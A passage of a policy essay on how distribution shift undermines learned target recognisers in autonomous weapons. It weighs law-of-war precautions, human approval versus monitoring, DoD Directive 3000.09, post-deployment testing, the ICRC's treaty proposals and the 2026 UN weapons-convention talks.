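The claim about tests is mathematically correct but easy to overstate. A developer can learn something about one place from tests in another. For example, the average loss from a change of radar angle was fairly regular, and the scores of similar landmine detectors in Italy were some guide to their scores in America. But testing can't cover a condition that nobody put on the list, however well the trials are chosen.

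### What the law of war demands

No rule in the law of war sets a maximum error rate. The law requires feasible precautions, which lawyers usually read as those that are practicable in the circumstances. A separate rule forbids weapons whose effects an attacker can't limit as the law requires. States have agreed on some of what follows for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. In a submission to the UN Secretary-General, the International Committee of the Red Cross quotes a 2023 report by a UN expert group, which confirmed that control over such weapons is needed to comply with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

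The error rate of a recogniser in an untested condition is unknown, whereas the scatter of a well-known gun has been measured. This difference answers the possible objection that every weapon has uncertain effects and that no gunner can promise where a shell will land.

Errors caused by shift also tend to occur together. Suppose an army launches 1,000 weapons that each have an independent 1% chance of hitting the wrong object. It can expect about ten mistakes and will nearly always see between 4 and 16. Now suppose 1,000 drones carry copies of one recogniser, and there is a 1% chance that the day's conditions make it fail every time. The expected number of mistakes is again ten, but the army will see either none or 1,000. A commander who watched the drones work perfectly for a month would have little reason to be confident that they would work in the next theatre.

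This makes it hard for an army to argue that it did "everything feasible" if it uses an untested recogniser among civilians when it could have tested it. It does not show that using an untested recogniser is always unlawful. If a tank column is crossing an empty desert, a recogniser that confuses a T-72 with a T-62 harms nobody the law protects. The amount of evidence an army needs should therefore depend on what else is near the target and on how far conditions differ from those in the tests.

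The premises thus support limiting these systems to tested conditions much better than they support a complete ban. But such a limit works only if someone notices when conditions have changed. Software can easily check the radar angle against a list, but new paint is harder to check for. If an army stops using its drones whenever it sees unfamiliar paint, the enemy can easily ground them by repainting its equipment.

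### Narrow uses

Defenders of learned targeting often reply that the argument leaves out narrow uses, such as attacking warships at sea. Warships are large, the background is mostly water, and few objects nearby resemble them. This reply has some merit, since many of the shortcuts learned from ground images depend on terrain.

Whether limits are justified depends heavily on where at sea a recogniser is used. A recogniser whose alarms are nearly all correct in a remote stretch of ocean could raise mostly false ones in a busy strait, where warships are a tiny share of the traffic. Its confidence scores may also fail to show that a ship is of an unfamiliar type, as in some of the tests by Awais and colleagues.

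The Patriot also had a narrow task in 2003, yet its missiles shot down two friendly jets. Limiting a system to "anti-ship" or "air defence" use is therefore not enough. A useful limit would specify the area, the expected traffic, the sensor and the types of target, and so would apply the argument for confinement, not make an exception to it.

### Human error as the standard of comparison

People misidentify targets too, and switching off a recogniser does not stop an army from attacking. If the alternative is a tired analyst with a worse error rate, forbidding the recogniser could lead to more civilian deaths. That is a good reason not to demand perfection, but the comparison has to test the analyst and the recogniser under the same conditions.

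Suppose a recogniser misidentifies 2% of objects in familiar conditions and 40% in unfamiliar ones, while people misidentify 10% in both. These numbers are invented, and in reality people also do worse in fog. The table gives the overall error rate for two possible wars.

| Who identifies the targets | One condition in ten unfamiliar | Half of conditions unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 10% |
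| Recogniser | 5.8% | 21% |
| Recogniser in familiar conditions, people elsewhere | 2.8% | 6% |

The recogniser does better than people overall as long as fewer than about 21% of the conditions are unfamiliar. But in both wars, using it only in familiar conditions works better still. So an army can accept that software is better than people on average and still have a strong reason to limit where it uses the software.

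The restricted policy works only if somebody notices that conditions have changed and enough trained people are available to take over. An army that cut its analysts because the recogniser did well in peacetime would not have them when it needed them. The software also may not be more accurate than people to begin with, since soldiers reportedly identified tanks more reliably than Maven's recognisers did.

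### Human approval of each strike

Human approval of every strike is only a partial safeguard against a recogniser's mistakes. The Pentagon usually argues that these mistakes are only bad suggestions because a person makes the decision. But a reviewer who doesn't know how accurate the system is in the present conditions can't tell how much weight to give its label, and people approved the strike on the school in Minab.

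In *AI for Military Decision-Making*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Probasco and colleagues (2025) discuss systems that advise commanders. They treat the presence of a human as insufficient by itself. Their recommendations include setting criteria for when commanders may rely on such a system, training operators in its limits, certifying it repeatedly and recording incidents. These measures limit use even though a person stays in charge.

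Human approval may also become less common. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revised US targeting doctrine that the military approved in April 2026 but did not publish. The doctrine describes an expected move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that the speed of future war and rivals' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems, but that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

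Both statements could be true, since the official described current practice and the doctrine concerns future practice. But monitoring is a weaker safeguard than approval. A person who must approve each strike can stop a bad one by doing nothing, whereas a person who monitors has to notice the error and intervene in time.

### What current rules ask of testing

Existing rules already require armies to review the legality of a new weapon before using it. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined, but Pentagon policy also requires legal reviews.

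A reviewing lawyer usually judges a weapon in its normal or expected use. Test-range data provide much of the evidence needed to judge a bomb, but for a recogniser the lawyer has to ask which places, seasons and disguises count as expected. Article 36 doesn't specify how much test data is enough. If the lawyer approves "attacks on armoured vehicles" without listing conditions, the approval covers conditions in which nobody has tested the recogniser.

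Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced the 2012 version. It requires weapon systems with autonomous functions to undergo realistic testing against adversaries who adapt and use practicable countermeasures. Systems must complete an attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for further input. The directive's description of what testing should cover fits the problem of shift well, but it does not specify a number of trials or a maximum error rate.

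According to Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive*, the directive also requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before its development and again before its deployment, unless it qualifies for a specific exemption. The exemptions cover, for example, some supervised systems that defend a base or a ship against incoming weapons. A Patriot-like system in a busy airspace could therefore avoid the senior review, although the ordinary testing rules would still apply.

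Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told reporters that the department's directive on autonomy in weapon systems "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense). Garamone (2023) notes in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that it still requires commanders and operators to use such weapons with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

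It also leaves out most of the software behind the best-known accuracy figures. Maven suggests targets but does not fire at them, so it falls outside the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. The evidence on shift supports this, because a recogniser mislabels the same truck whether its output goes to a missile or to an analyst's screen. The consequences differ, so the rules for the two cases need not be identical.

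The 2023 text may soon be out of date. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, the White House ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by late November. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote a letter warning of the risks of a rapid revision and asking how the Pentagon would mitigate them if the new text shortened testing or limited human judgement over the use of force. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) sees a more basic problem in the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

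### Testing after deployment

A 2023 study by the US National Academies, *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems for the Department of the Air Force*, found that the Air Force had not yet developed a standard, repeatable process for testing AI. The study went further than the directive on testing after a system enters service, recommending that it continue throughout the system's life. It also recommended that the Air Force appoint a senior official to champion testing.

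Continuous testing answers part of the argument for limits. An army can't test in advance for a disguise that doesn't exist yet, but if it checks a sample of its recogniser's outputs every week, it will soon detect a large drop in accuracy. If accuracy falls from 90% to 40%, a random sample of 30 correctly labelled images will almost certainly reveal it. However, somebody has to label the sample without relying on the recogniser, and testing can't prevent attacks made before the drop is detected.

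There are signs that practice falls short of this. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditor that works for Congress, published a survey of officials in charge of ten Pentagon AI projects, including tools that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the main results:

- Six of the ten said that their teams had identified risks in operational use.
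- Four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI.
- Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, so answers from ten officials can't show how common these problems are. Some of the ten projects were also at an early stage. Identifying a risk may be a good sign, since the other four teams had either found none or not looked. The answers about monitoring are harder to excuse, because monitoring is one of the few defences against conditions that nobody listed. The office that promotes the principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026.

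### Whether retraining reopens a review

An army can retrain a recogniser that fails on striped trucks, as the United States did with Maven in Ukraine and as Ukraine says it is doing now. Supporters of these systems argue that quick retraining makes limits unnecessary because any such failure will be brief. But the retrained recogniser is a new model, and because of underspecification it may behave differently in the field even if its test score is unchanged.

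Directive 3000.09 requires further testing when a system changes after its main operational test, including through machine learning, to check that it still works as intended and has kept its safety features. It requires a new senior review only if the algorithms, mission, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. A new theatre could therefore trigger another review of an autonomous weapon even if its software had not changed. The directive doesn't specify how large a difference is substantial, so offices could disagree about whether the same update requires a new review.

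The Pentagon has recently moved towards fewer repeat reviews of weapons used against drones. On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum directing the armed services not to repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to the official announcement carried in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States*. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that approvers must use existing test results from other services and commands to help commanders who face the same threat.

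Reusing test results makes sense for a radio or a gun mount, but for a recogniser it assumes that a result from one place holds in another. Two places with the same threat may still differ in background or civilian traffic. A reviewer could object under the memorandum by treating new weights or a new landscape as a material change. The memorandum covers only counter-drone systems and does not change the rules on when troops may use them.

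The memorandum also reasonably tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay, since a base without working defences can lose people to a drone attack during a legal review. Legal reviews under the memorandum should generally take no more than ten days, which is fast for a weapon but slow for software that is updated often. If engineers retrained a recogniser every week and each version needed a ten-day review, every version would be obsolete before its review ended.

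The loss from testing can be modest by comparison. In the earlier example of an enemy that repaints its trucks every four weeks, an army that takes seven days to update its recogniser finds 77.5% of vehicles on average. Three extra days of testing lower that to 72.1%. Whether testing is worth that loss depends on how often it catches a bad update and how much harm the update would do, but the loss is a weak reason to skip testing altogether.

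One way to update a system quickly and still review it would be to approve the retraining process and a fixed set of tests in advance. Each new version could enter service without a full review if it passed tests on old conditions, on the new disguise and on civilian vehicles with similar markings. A change of theatre, sensor or target type would still need a full review. This would work only if somebody kept the test images out of the training data and regularly added new ones.

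### The Red Cross position

The ICRC (2026) wants a treaty that would ban two groups of autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The ban would cover weapons designed or used to target people directly, and unpredictable ones "whose functioning and effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted or explained". For all others, the treaty would limit the types of target and how long, how widely and on what scale the weapons operate. Armies could use them only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, and a human would have to be able to supervise them and switch them off.

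Several of these limits would reduce the harm from shift, even though the ICRC proposes them for broader legal and ethical reasons. A weapon that operates for an hour in a small area is less likely to encounter new conditions than one that operates for a week over a wide area. A limit on scale reduces the damage when every copy of a recogniser fails at once. Keeping the weapons away from civilians makes the remaining errors less harmful.

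In August the ICRC (2026) asked states to allow autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Other objects, such as a pick-up truck or a bridge, become lawful targets only through their use, location or purpose, which can change while the object looks the same. The restriction would therefore remove much of the concept shift described earlier, though not errors caused by snow or decoys. The proposed ban on targeting people would exclude the systems whose labels are hardest to verify, but only where the weapon itself selects the person. A system like Lavender, whose users said an officer approved each name, would probably fall outside both rules.

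The word "sufficiently" in the definition of unpredictable weapons leaves open the main question of how predictable a weapon must be. A strict reading would require a bound on the weapon's error rate in every condition it might encounter. No learned recogniser can meet that standard, because the possible conditions are endless. Many could pass under a looser reading, which would require testing only under listed conditions, provided the weapon can operate only under those conditions. Negotiators would have to choose between these readings or leave the choice to each state's own weapons review.

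### States and the UN talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Before its five-day review conference in November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, a Khaama Press article relaying a Reuters report, states that about 100 countries favour binding rules within a fairly short time. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. Decisions under the convention need consensus, so a single objection can block them.

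All three opponents have long maintained that the existing law of war already covers autonomous weapons. They are right that distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to an attack whatever software helped to plan it. Supporters of a treaty reply that these general duties don't specify how much testing is enough or when a system must stop. National reviews under existing law could settle those questions, but the states that conduct them rarely publish the results, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviews do so.

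A state that confines its recognisers to tested conditions may also worry about fighting one that doesn't. The new US targeting doctrine cites adversaries' advances as a reason why full autonomy may become necessary. The worry is strongest for defence against fast missiles and drone swarms, where a human decision may come too late. It is weaker for strikes on buildings or vehicles behind the front, where an army usually has time to check.

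The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that a group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which may or may not be a binding protocol. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement concluded by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding agreement was still open. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one.

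The experts already have a draft list of elements. In another August paper, the ICRC (2026) wrote that the list reflects where states' views have converged, but that a binding treaty would need several more elements to address the main problems.

Support outside the convention is wider. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly that, according to the ICRC, calls for states to negotiate an instrument. Asia Times reported that 156 states had voted a year earlier for a resolution about the "serious challenges and concerns" raised by autonomous weapons. Such votes aren't binding, and a state can support negotiations without agreeing on what the rules should forbid.

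Supporters also have a way round the consensus rule. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) points out that a majority of the convention's members, 65 or more, could convene a negotiating conference open to all states. Judging by the number of countries that favour binding rules, supporters could probably reach that threshold. The treaty would bind only the states that joined it, so the United States, Russia and Israel could stay out and keep setting their own standards for testing.
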